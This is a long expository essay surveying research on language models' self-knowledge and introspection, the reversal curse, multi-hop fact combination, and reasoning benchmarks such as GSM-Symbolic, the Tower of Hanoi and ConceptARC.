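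The model learned to make good choices before it could describe how it made them. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only about 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, though the model was never trained to report its weights. In the main experiment, only the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to describe its choices. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters made good choices, but their reports tended to be the reverse of what they did.

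Atkinson and colleagues found that the information about preferences had moved to earlier layers by the time the reports became accurate. They suggest that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words could then use that information. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-weight model. Its reports became much more accurate than when they trained all 40. They also measured which parts of the fine-tuned weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap was 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means identical.

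This is some of the best evidence that a model can state what it uses, because random weights rule out common sense as the source and the overlap suggests a shared cause. However, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged, a model might have stored the fact that Samsa hates noise and could report it without observing any of its decisions. Such a model would still have explicit knowledge of the preference, which doesn't require self-observation.

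### When an outsider could give the same report

People also give confident but wrong explanations of their own behaviour. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position. In other experiments, people who only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on common beliefs about what causes what, and Claude's account of carrying the 1 looks very similar.

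The comparison with outsiders is also a good test for models. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald used it in 2025 to study 21 models' knowledge of grammar. They asked each model which of two sentences was grammatical, and separately measured which sentence it gave the higher probability. If a model draws on its own knowledge when it answers, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a similar model's. The models often judged grammar well, but the study found no evidence of this closer match.

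Training can improve models' ability to predict their own behaviour. Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same facts for both. The first model did better. However, it might have done so by doing the task as usual and reporting the result, which is useful but need not involve any insight into how it reaches its answers. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models questions such as whether changing the prompt would change their answer. Current models had some skill at this but made systematic mistakes. Reinforcement learning improved their scores, though the gains did not consistently seem to come from access to their own decision process.

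Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain whether removing a hint from a question would change its answer, using explanations that correctly described its behaviour before this training. The training slightly changed that behaviour, making some of the explanations out of date. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79 percent of the time, which it could not have learned to do by copying the explanations it was given.

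Guo and colleagues also changed the model's activations at many points. Changes that affected its answers tended to affect its explanations in the same way, with a correlation of 0.89. The effect appeared only when they also trained the model to keep its behaviour close to what it had been. Without this training, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new, and the correlation fell to 0.53. Ordinary training may therefore leave a model's explanations disconnected from its behaviour, but this is avoidable. However, explaining whether a hint matters is much easier than explaining how one adds two numbers.

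### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

A model might also fail to state a fact that its activations contain. In 2025, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues looked for such hidden knowledge in three models. They collected many possible answers to each factual question and tested how reliably a model ranked right answers above wrong ones. Ranking the answers with a probe trained on the model's activations worked an average of 40 percent better than ranking them by the probability the model gave them. In some cases the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

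As with any probe, success does not show that the model used the information. Gekhman's result therefore differs from the addition case, in which the model used a method it could not describe. The hidden facts may have no effect until a researcher looks for them.

Wang and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Detection–Extraction Gap* that reasoning models know an answer before they can state it. They stopped Qwen3-32B after the first tenth of its written reasoning on each of 500 mathematics problems. From that point, they let it continue freely eight times, and separately added words that forced it to give a final answer immediately. On 208 problems, at least six of the eight free continuations reached the right answer but the forced answer was wrong. In one case, the right answer was 256 and the forced answer was 4, a value from partway through the calculation.

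But the model could have worked out the answer during the free continuation, which contains more reasoning. If we stop a student after the first line of a calculation and then let her finish, a correct answer does not show that she knew it when we stopped her. Wang and Zhu say that they measure behaviour and make no claim about internal states, which fits the evidence better than their statements about what the model "knows". The result does show that a wrong answer given under pressure is poor evidence of what a model can work out.

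The form of the question also matters. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models short lists of words and a simple rule, such as that a word must contain a double letter. They asked whether single words fitted the rule, and separately asked for all the words that did. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 for a perfect answer and falls when a model leaves out correct items or includes wrong ones. Between the Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 72 billion weights, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging single words and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

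The models could see every word and had been told the rule, so they did not fail for lack of information. When Chen and colleagues asked them to write the rule as a computer program, the programs scored about 0.99. The models seem to have difficulty making many judgements in a single pass while also deciding when to stop. Written reasoning reduced the gap for GPT-5.1 from 0.26 to 0.01. It helped less reliably when models had to write tests for computer programs, where the instructions gave no compact rule to restate. Someone who asked these models only for a list would have underestimated what they could recognise.

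### Detecting a planted thought

Researchers can test self-reports more directly by changing a model's activations and asking whether it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) does this with a method called concept injection. In one example, Lindsey took Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a prompt written in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt, which gave a direction for capital letters. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a thought, added the direction to its activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude said that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting.

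Claude reported the injection before it had written anything about shouting, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. Other models did so less often. Lindsey proposed four criteria for calling such a report introspective:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is true.
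- Grounding: the state causes the description, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the influence does not pass through text that the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in that state, and does not simply turn the state into words.

Claude's explanation of how it adds fails the first criterion. A model that calls itself a neural network because its developers trained it to do so meets the first but not the second. The fourth is the hardest to test. If a researcher strengthens the concept of love and asks a model what it is thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" only because that word had become more likely. Asking whether it notices an unusual thought is a better test, because strengthening the concept of love does not by itself make "yes" more likely.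 Lindsey calls this evidence indirect and does not claim to have shown that the model meets the fourth criterion.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think such evidence is too weak. A model in Lindsey's experiment could have detected something odd without recognising that it came from a change to its activations. To separate these possibilities, they added "gaslight" trials, in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept without directly altering its activations. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used.

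Singh and colleagues also re-examined studies in which models learned to predict labels based on their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the models might not have used their activations in any special way. They argue that better results on the gaslight test would not settle the matter either, because a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a threshold. Such a program would be accurate without representing its own state.

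Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) answered part of this criticism with a stricter task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or none, and asked which word they had changed. The text was the same every time, and only the first token of the answer counted. Three open models chose the right word 44 to 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Random changes of the same size did not produce this result, so the models were not simply responding to the size of the change. But Zou and colleagues had selected the concepts that worked best, so the figures would probably be lower for concepts in general.

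Zou and colleagues traced the reports to two groups of attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Gate heads affected whether the model reported a change, and router heads affected which word it named. When they reset the gate heads to their normal values, the model reported changes less often, even though the router heads still had information about the position. Macar and colleagues had earlier found a similar arrangement, in which a model answers "no" by default and evidence of an injection suppresses that answer.

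These studies make it hard to dismiss the reports as invention, because they identify parts of the model that connect the internal change to the answer. They do not show that the model represents the change as one occurring within itself, which is what Singh and colleagues ask for. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal anomaly already counts as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about what "introspection" means. The larger limitation for the question of explicit knowledge is that all these experiments test whether a model can report that a concept is present, so a model could pass every one of them and still be wrong about how it adds numbers.

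### Knowing when it does not know

Declining to answer depends on a simpler kind of self-knowledge. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit that makes it decline questions by default. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, features for known people suppress this circuit and the model answers. The circuit stays active for an invented name, such as Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the features for known answers anyway, the model confidently stated that Batkin played chess. A model can also make up an answer without such interference if it recognises a name but knows little about the person. Recognising a name is only a rough substitute for knowing the answer, and people make similar mistakes when a question feels familiar.

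A tester can also measure how often a model guesses when it should decline. One way is to take the questions it did not answer correctly and calculate the share it answered wrongly instead of admitting that it did not know. A low rate does not require self-knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score zero. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models could estimate fairly well whether their answers were right, but such a model may still have a high rate if its training rewarded guessing. To check for this, a tester could ask for a confidence estimate with each answer. If the wrong guesses came with low estimates, the model would have had the information it needed to decline.

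## Whether a fact learned in one form can be used in others

A language model may fail to answer a question whose answer was in its training text, because the text stated the fact in a different form. People usually depend less on the form in which they learned a fact. Someone who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. If they also know that she was born in 1937, they can compare her age with another astronaut's, or work out that the first woman in space was born before the Second World War. We would doubt that someone understood the sentence if they could do none of this, however reliably they repeated it. Comprehension includes reasoning from what one knows, so it seems to require being able to reverse a fact, compare it with others and combine it with them.

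### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models that learn a fact in one order often cannot give it in the reverse order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities. Some statements gave the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and others gave the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne"). Each group contained 30 facts, and the researchers worded each fact in 30 ways without changing the order of name and description.

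GPT-3 learned the facts in the order it had seen them. It produced the right name for 96.7 percent of the descriptions in the second group, and the exact description for 50 percent of the names in the first. When the researchers asked in the opposite order, both figures fell to about zero. After a description from the first group, GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. Larger models did no better, and including facts about other celebrities in both orders did not help.

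When the statement was in the prompt instead, GPT-3 reversed it almost every time, even in a version with only 350 million weights. The models could therefore make the inference, but training on a statement did not teach them its reverse.

Swapping the two halves of a true sentence can make it false, since all cats are mammals but not all mammals are cats. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines a fair test as one that uses the proper inverse of the relation, such as "child of" for "parent of". Tests with the invented celebrities meet this condition because each description fits only one person.

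Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. When asked for a parent of each of 1,000 celebrities, it answered correctly 79 percent of the time, for example naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. The researchers then gave it the parent's name from each of the 1,573 parent-child pairs it had supplied and asked for the child. It succeeded on only 33 percent, even with ten attempts at each. The real gap is wider than the difference between 79 and 33 percent, because the second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction.

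This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because the researchers did not know how often GPT-4's training text stated each fact in each order. OpenAI might also have trained GPT-4 not to identify private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

### Why training links the words in one direction

During training, a model predicts each token from the tokens before it. If we write A for the name and B for the description, and ignore the words between them, the model's error on the sentence "A is B" is

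−log P(A) − log P(B | A).

Training reduces this error by making B more probable after A. The answer to a reversed question depends on P(A | B), the probability of the name given the description, which is not in the formula.

In the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the film's title comes after her name, so the model's prediction of "Daphne" cannot link the title to her name. After "is the director of", the model has to predict the title, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the activations her name produces make the title more probable. When someone later asks who directed *A Journey Through Time*, the network starts from the title. The changed weights respond to her name, so they contribute little.

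Berglund and colleagues offer this only as a sketch of an explanation, but cite other findings that fit it. Kevin Meng's method of editing a model, which could make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, also changes a fact in only one direction. Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples affected a model's answers, and found that examples in the same order as the question had far more effect than examples in the reverse order.

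Writers state well-known facts in both orders, which partly hides the problem, but rare facts may appear in only one. For this reason, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the curse would remain even if a model were trained on the entire internet. They propose training on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

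Other training methods also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues kept the usual objective of predicting the next token and changed only the fine-tuning data. Their 1-billion-weight model got 50 percent of reversals right, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone. The curse is therefore not an inherent limit of models trained to predict the next token.

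It is less clear that these remedies give a model a single fact that it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that had learned to reverse facts by being trained to restore hidden words. Reversal worked only if training had made the model predict the name itself. The models' internal representations suggested that they stored the forward and reverse versions as separate entries. If so, the two answers look like uses of the same knowledge but lack the common cause that Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires.

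### Facts that a model can recite but not retrieve

A model can also fail to answer a question in the forward direction. For *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated biographies of 100,000 invented people to control exactly what a model had seen. One biography says that Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, then gives her birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

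When the training text contained one biography per person, always in the same order, the network could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. Making the network several times larger and showing it each biography 1,350 times did not solve the problem. When the text contained five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences shuffled, the network answered 96.6 percent of the questions correctly.

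Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In a network trained on one biography per person, a probe could rarely identify a person's employer until just before the employer's name appeared. The network seemed to predict the employer from all the preceding text, as if it had learned that someone born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, who studied communications at MIT, works for Meta. A question that mentions only Anya's name lacks those cues. After training on the varied biographies, the probe could identify nearly all the facts as soon as the network had processed the name.

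Training on varied biographies of some people also made the model better at retrieving facts about people who had only one biography. The model had apparently learned a general way to attach facts to names. This is encouraging for models trained on the internet, where famous people appear in many texts and obscure people in few. But it also means that reciting a passage is very poor evidence that a model can use the information in it.

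### Comparing facts without writing them down

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li took networks that could retrieve almost every fact and asked questions that required one further step. For example, was Anya born in an even-numbered month? They also gave each of 100 university subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had studied the luckier one. Some networks learned to answer immediately, while others learned to write the relevant facts first, such as "Communications; Music". These are the results on new people after training on questions about 50,000 others:

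| Question | Guessing | Immediate answer | Facts written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Who was born in a later month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Who studied the luckier subject? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference in luckiness? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The last column shows that the networks could retrieve the subjects and learn the scores. However, they could not apply the scores to subjects they had not written down. Even with 2.5 million training examples, they barely did better than guessing which subject was luckier. The results in the first row are much better, but they took 50,000 examples, far more than should be needed to sort 12 months into odd and even. Practice at writing the facts first did not help when the networks later had to answer immediately.

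The networks failed almost completely at identifying a person from their attributes. Even when a question listed all six facts about someone, the networks could not give even a first name unless the training text had placed some of those facts before the name. Writing out intermediate steps does not directly solve this, because a network that cannot get from the facts to the name cannot write the name down either. But it can sometimes turn a backward search into a forward one. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could identify the Bible verse before a given one by writing the verse's number, subtracting 1 and recalling the verse with that number. The sentences in *Pride and Prejudice* are not numbered, and GPT-4 gave the next sentence correctly 65.9 percent of the time but the preceding one only 0.8 percent of the time.

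### Combining two facts

To answer a question about the capital of the country where a person was born, we first have to recall the country. Researchers call this a two-hop question and the country its bridge. In a 2023 paper, Ofir Press and colleagues measured how often models fail such questions even though they can answer both parts separately. They called this rate the compositionality gap. If a model knows both facts for 100 questions but answers only 60 of those questions correctly, the gap is 40 percent.

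A model can correctly answer a question that links two facts without combining them. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it might say "Yoko Ono" because her name often appears near the song's title, without using the fact that John Lennon performed it. When Sohee Yang and colleagues tested models on such two-hop questions in 2024, the results varied greatly with the subject of the question. Later work by Yang and colleagues suggested that memorised answers could explain much, but not all, of the models' success.

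In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts so that the models could not have already memorised the answers. They fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing", which never appeared in the same training document. To teach the models to combine facts, they also trained them on 450 other sets of facts, along with answers to questions that required combining them. Then they asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. The models usually answered correctly when they could first write out that Russ's spouse was Hay, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

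One possible reason is the order of a network's layers. Suppose the weights linking Russ to Hay are in layer 20, and those linking Hay to Showing are in layer 10. When the network processes the question, layer 10 runs before the activations contain anything about Hay. Layer 20 then supplies "Hay", but the activations cannot go back to layer 10, and the later layers have no information about where Hay was born. If the model writes "Hay", however, the name becomes part of its input and passes through every layer, so layer 10 can supply "Showing". The model can answer without writing "Hay" first only if the first fact becomes available in an earlier layer than the one that holds the second.

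This cannot be the whole explanation, because facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still failed. They trained another model to represent the spouse partway through the network, and it failed too. They suspect that the network learns different representations of Hay from the two facts, because it has to produce the name in the first and look something up about it in the second. When the model writes the name, the name becomes an input, as it is in the second fact.

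The same researchers found that Llama 3 could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from its original training. For example, they taught it that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, had Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created her favourite language. It answered such questions correctly about 20 percent of the time without writing out intermediate steps. It knew the real-world fact about 65 percent of the time, so it combined the two facts in roughly 30 percent of the cases where it knew both. That rate is low, but the model could not have achieved it by memorising the answers.

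Anthropic's researchers found direct evidence of an intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before producing "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model also had a direct pathway from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step one.

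The steps do not always occur in order, though. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined two-hop questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. At the last token of the question, the final answer became readable at about layer 10 on average, slightly before the bridge, at about layer 12. The model may have used a shortcut, or it may have found the bridge while processing an earlier word. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier work in which models retrieved the bridge correctly but their higher layers often did not use it.

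### What newer models can do

Recent models have become much better at combining facts, so Allen-Zhu and Li's view that such limitations might be inherent in language models and hard to overcome by making them larger now looks wrong for this task. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt asked models to combine facts that rarely occur together and answer without written reasoning. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of two-hop questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34 percent of three-hop questions correctly, but every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Because Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning entirely, any answer returned with reasoning counted as wrong. There is a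 small chance that Gemini's scores are still too high, because the service running the model may sometimes have left out the reasoning behind an answer.

Gemini scored only 46 percent on two-hop questions until Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers contained no useful information, but they gave the network more tokens to process before answering. Some of the earlier failures may have come from too little computation rather than missing knowledge. By September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* put Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops, even when some of the facts were fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post suggests that looping, in which activations pass through the same layers more than once, suits such questions well. For example, a looped network could return to layer 10 after finding Hay in layer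 20.

Small models still have trouble combining facts, even when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion weights on at least a trillion tokens each. A prompt gave three people's birth years and then said, for example, that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The models had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Most did no better than guessing among the three years, which would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers reached about 50 percent, but most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models had no training in following instructions. By contrast, Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 could follow two or three links through tables of facts without error if the prompt repeated the problem and the tables.

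Putting a fact in the prompt makes it much easier for a model to use, but does not guarantee that the model will use it. The fact is easier to use because the network's attention components give it access to the original sentence in whatever order the question requires. Facts stored in the weights are available only through links formed during training.

The reversal problem has changed less. The studies by Ma and by Coda-Forno show that in 2026 a model still needs training that predicts the name from the description, or some special preparation. They do not measure how often the leading chatbots fail on questions about real people. Developers can rewrite rare facts in several orders before training, and a chatbot with a search engine can add the relevant page to its prompt. Either would improve the chatbot's answers without changing what the model learns from a single sentence.

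### Whether people have the same problem

People also find some kinds of backward recall difficult. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and someone who knows a poem by heart may have to start from an earlier line to find the one before a given line. GPT-4 had similar difficulty with *Pride and Prejudice* and used a similar method with Bible verses. Berglund and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Shu-Chen Li and Stephan Lewandowsky, in which changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected people's backward recall but not their forward recall. The two directions may therefore rely on different processes in people too.

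But the alphabet is a long sequence that people learn by rote, whereas the statement about Uriah Hawthorne links one person to one work. Michael Kahana argued in 2002, from experiments on word pairs, that people recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as stark as the one in GPT-3, which assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

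It is harder to compare models with people on the celebrity test. Many people who could name Tom Cruise's mother might not recognise the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer. A participant in the forum discussion *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse* describes a test that asks one large group to name Cruise's mother and another to name Pfeiffer's son. We would expect the first group to do better just because Cruise is more famous. A fair test would also have to check that people could name the parent when given the child, as the researchers did with GPT-4.

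People may also practise reversing a fact without noticing. Someone who reads that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can think about the sentence and tell themselves who the composer was, whereas a network in ordinary pretraining only predicts the sentence's tokens. The same network can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt, so developers could have a model write out such consequences of facts and then train it on them. That would give the model some of the practice that people get while reading, although Coda-Forno's results suggest that it might still store the two directions separately.

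## What reasoning tests and mathematical proofs show

In most of the experiments on stored facts, models had to answer without writing anything first. Reasoning tests usually let them write out their steps, but a model can still pass by using a shortcut, or fail for reasons that have little to do with the concepts involved, such as the length of the answer.

### School problems with small changes

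By 2024, leading models correctly answered about 95 percent of the school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K benchmark, and many researchers suspected that the models had seen the problems in training. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of these problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o's score fell only from 95.0 to 94.9 percent. When the researchers made the problems two steps longer, GPT-4o's score fell to 88.0 percent, but OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview still scored 94.0 percent.

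Adding irrelevant remarks to the problems lowered scores more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. On problems with such remarks, GPT-4o scored 63.1 percent and o1-preview 77.4 percent. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

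The results with new numbers give this explanation little support. If a model can answer 80 percent of such problems, chance alone will typically change its score by about four points from one set of 100 to another. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that chance could explain why most of the models scored lower.

The kiwi result is harder to dismiss, but children make similar mistakes. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six calculated an age from those numbers. They presumably knew that counting animals does not reveal anyone's age, but had learned that the numbers in a school problem are there to be used. GPT-4o may have learned the same habit from the same kind of problem. If so, it knew that small kiwis are still kiwis but failed to use that knowledge.

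Current reasoning models handle new numbers and extra steps well, and they answer the kiwi problem correctly. But that problem became famous two years ago, so it may have been in their training data. A tester would now have to invent new distractions to find out whether irrelevant details still mislead the models.

### Puzzles with very long solutions

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles passed a certain size. Their best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player has to move the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, then move the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of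 moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks but never with ten. When the researchers put the algorithm in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it, it still failed at about the same size. The models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they were well below their output limit.

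Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude Opus as a co-author. He later said he had meant it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but it made three serious objections. The largest puzzles required longer answers than the models could give, and the models sometimes wrote that they were stopping for this reason. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, models wrote one that worked.

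The output limit explains only part of the failure. At roughly ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks would take about 80,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude could write, but ten disks need only about 10,000. A better explanation for the failures at ten disks is that small errors add up, so a steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse as solutions get longer. If a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, it will complete the 31 moves for five disks without an error 97 percent of the time, but the 1,023 moves for ten disks only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per move, it would almost never complete the ten-disk solution.

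In the river-crossing puzzle, several people, each paired with an agent, have to cross in a small boat, and nobody may be with another person's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so failures on those puzzles are not evidence of poor reasoning. But Claude also failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that it had seen few examples of that size in training. Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reported that reasoning models could solve crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Crossings that large require a boat for at least four, which lets one pair ferry the others over one pair at a time. The solution repeats this simple pattern, so its length was not an obstacle. On the Tower of Hanoi, the same researchers found that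 models still went wrong at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution in stages.

The study by Shojaee and colleagues therefore showed that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure, even when they were given it. It did not show that they failed to understand the procedure. Someone who understands it perfectly would probably also lose track while writing 1,023 moves without any disks to look at. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues divided the 20-disk puzzle into single moves, used separate calls to a small model for each move, and chose among the answers by vote. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

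The program that Lawsen requested also does not show that the models understood the puzzle, because many textbooks contain a program for the Tower of Hanoi. It would be better evidence if a model wrote a program for a version with an unfamiliar rule and explained why the usual method no longer worked.

### Right answers from wrong rules

Researchers can also ask a model to state the rule behind its answer. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), using the ConceptARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows several coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles test simple concepts such as "inside", "above" and "same". Beger and colleagues scored the new grid and judged whether the stated rule was wrong, the one the puzzle's designer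 intended, or one that fit the grids shown only by coincidence.

When the grids were given as text, with a digit for each colour, the best models produced about as many correct grids as people did, but their rules described the intended concept far less often than people's did. Suppose the designer's rule is "keep the largest shape", and the largest shape in every example happens to have the colour with the highest digit. A model that keeps the shape with the highest digit will get those grids right but fail when the largest shape is a different colour. Scoring only the grids would not reveal that the model was using the wrong rule.

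A model could solve a puzzle with the right concept and then misdescribe its method, as Claude did with addition. Beger and colleagues' results do not distinguish this case from one in which the model actually used a shortcut. In both cases, the model lacks explicit knowledge of the concept, since it cannot state what the puzzle required.

When the grids came as pictures, the models got far fewer right than when they came as text, but they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Judging the models by their answers alone would therefore overestimate their grasp of the concepts in text and underestimate it in pictures.

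### Applying a rule and finding one

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, November 2026) separates finding a rule from applying it. The title comes from W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "animal" or "white", and one example cannot settle which. The researchers gave vision-language models, which process images as well as text, one picture of an invented creature that fitted a concept and several pictures of creatures that did not. The models then had to say whether new creatures fitted the concept.

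Suppose the first creature is cat-shaped, furry and striped, and that just one of these attributes defines the concept. If neither a furry, spotted bird nor a scaly, striped fish fits, the concept can't be "furry" or "striped", so it must be "cat-shaped". A furry, striped bird that didn't fit would have ruled out both alternatives at once. Most models did better with examples of that kind, which don't require them to combine evidence from several pictures.

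Ogata and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models under several conditions, including one that supplied the rule and another that supplied the true attributes of every creature but left the model to find the rule. They averaged each model's accuracy on creatures that fitted and creatures that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Rule supplied | Attributes supplied | Pictures only |
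|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.000 | 0.610 | 0.563 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.849 | 0.671 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.617 |

When given the rule, 13 of the 16 models made no mistakes. When they had to infer it from the attributes, all 16 scored between 0.460 and 0.959, and half scored below 0.68. The largest InternVL model could nearly always find the rule from a description, so its main difficulty was recognizing the attributes in the pictures. The smaller Qwen model had trouble finding the rule even with a correct description of every creature.

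Applying a rule in this test takes little more than checking one attribute. The potemkin study found much higher error rates because its tasks, such as writing a slant rhyme, required more than that. But the perfect scores show that the models don't fail because they are unable to use an attribute such as "striped". They fail at working out that it is the attribute that matters. Splitting the work into separate steps for listing possible rules, eliminating them and applying what was left improved three of the larger models, which supports this reading. Qwen3-VL 32B, for instance, went from 0.551 to 0.693 without receiving any new information about the creatures.

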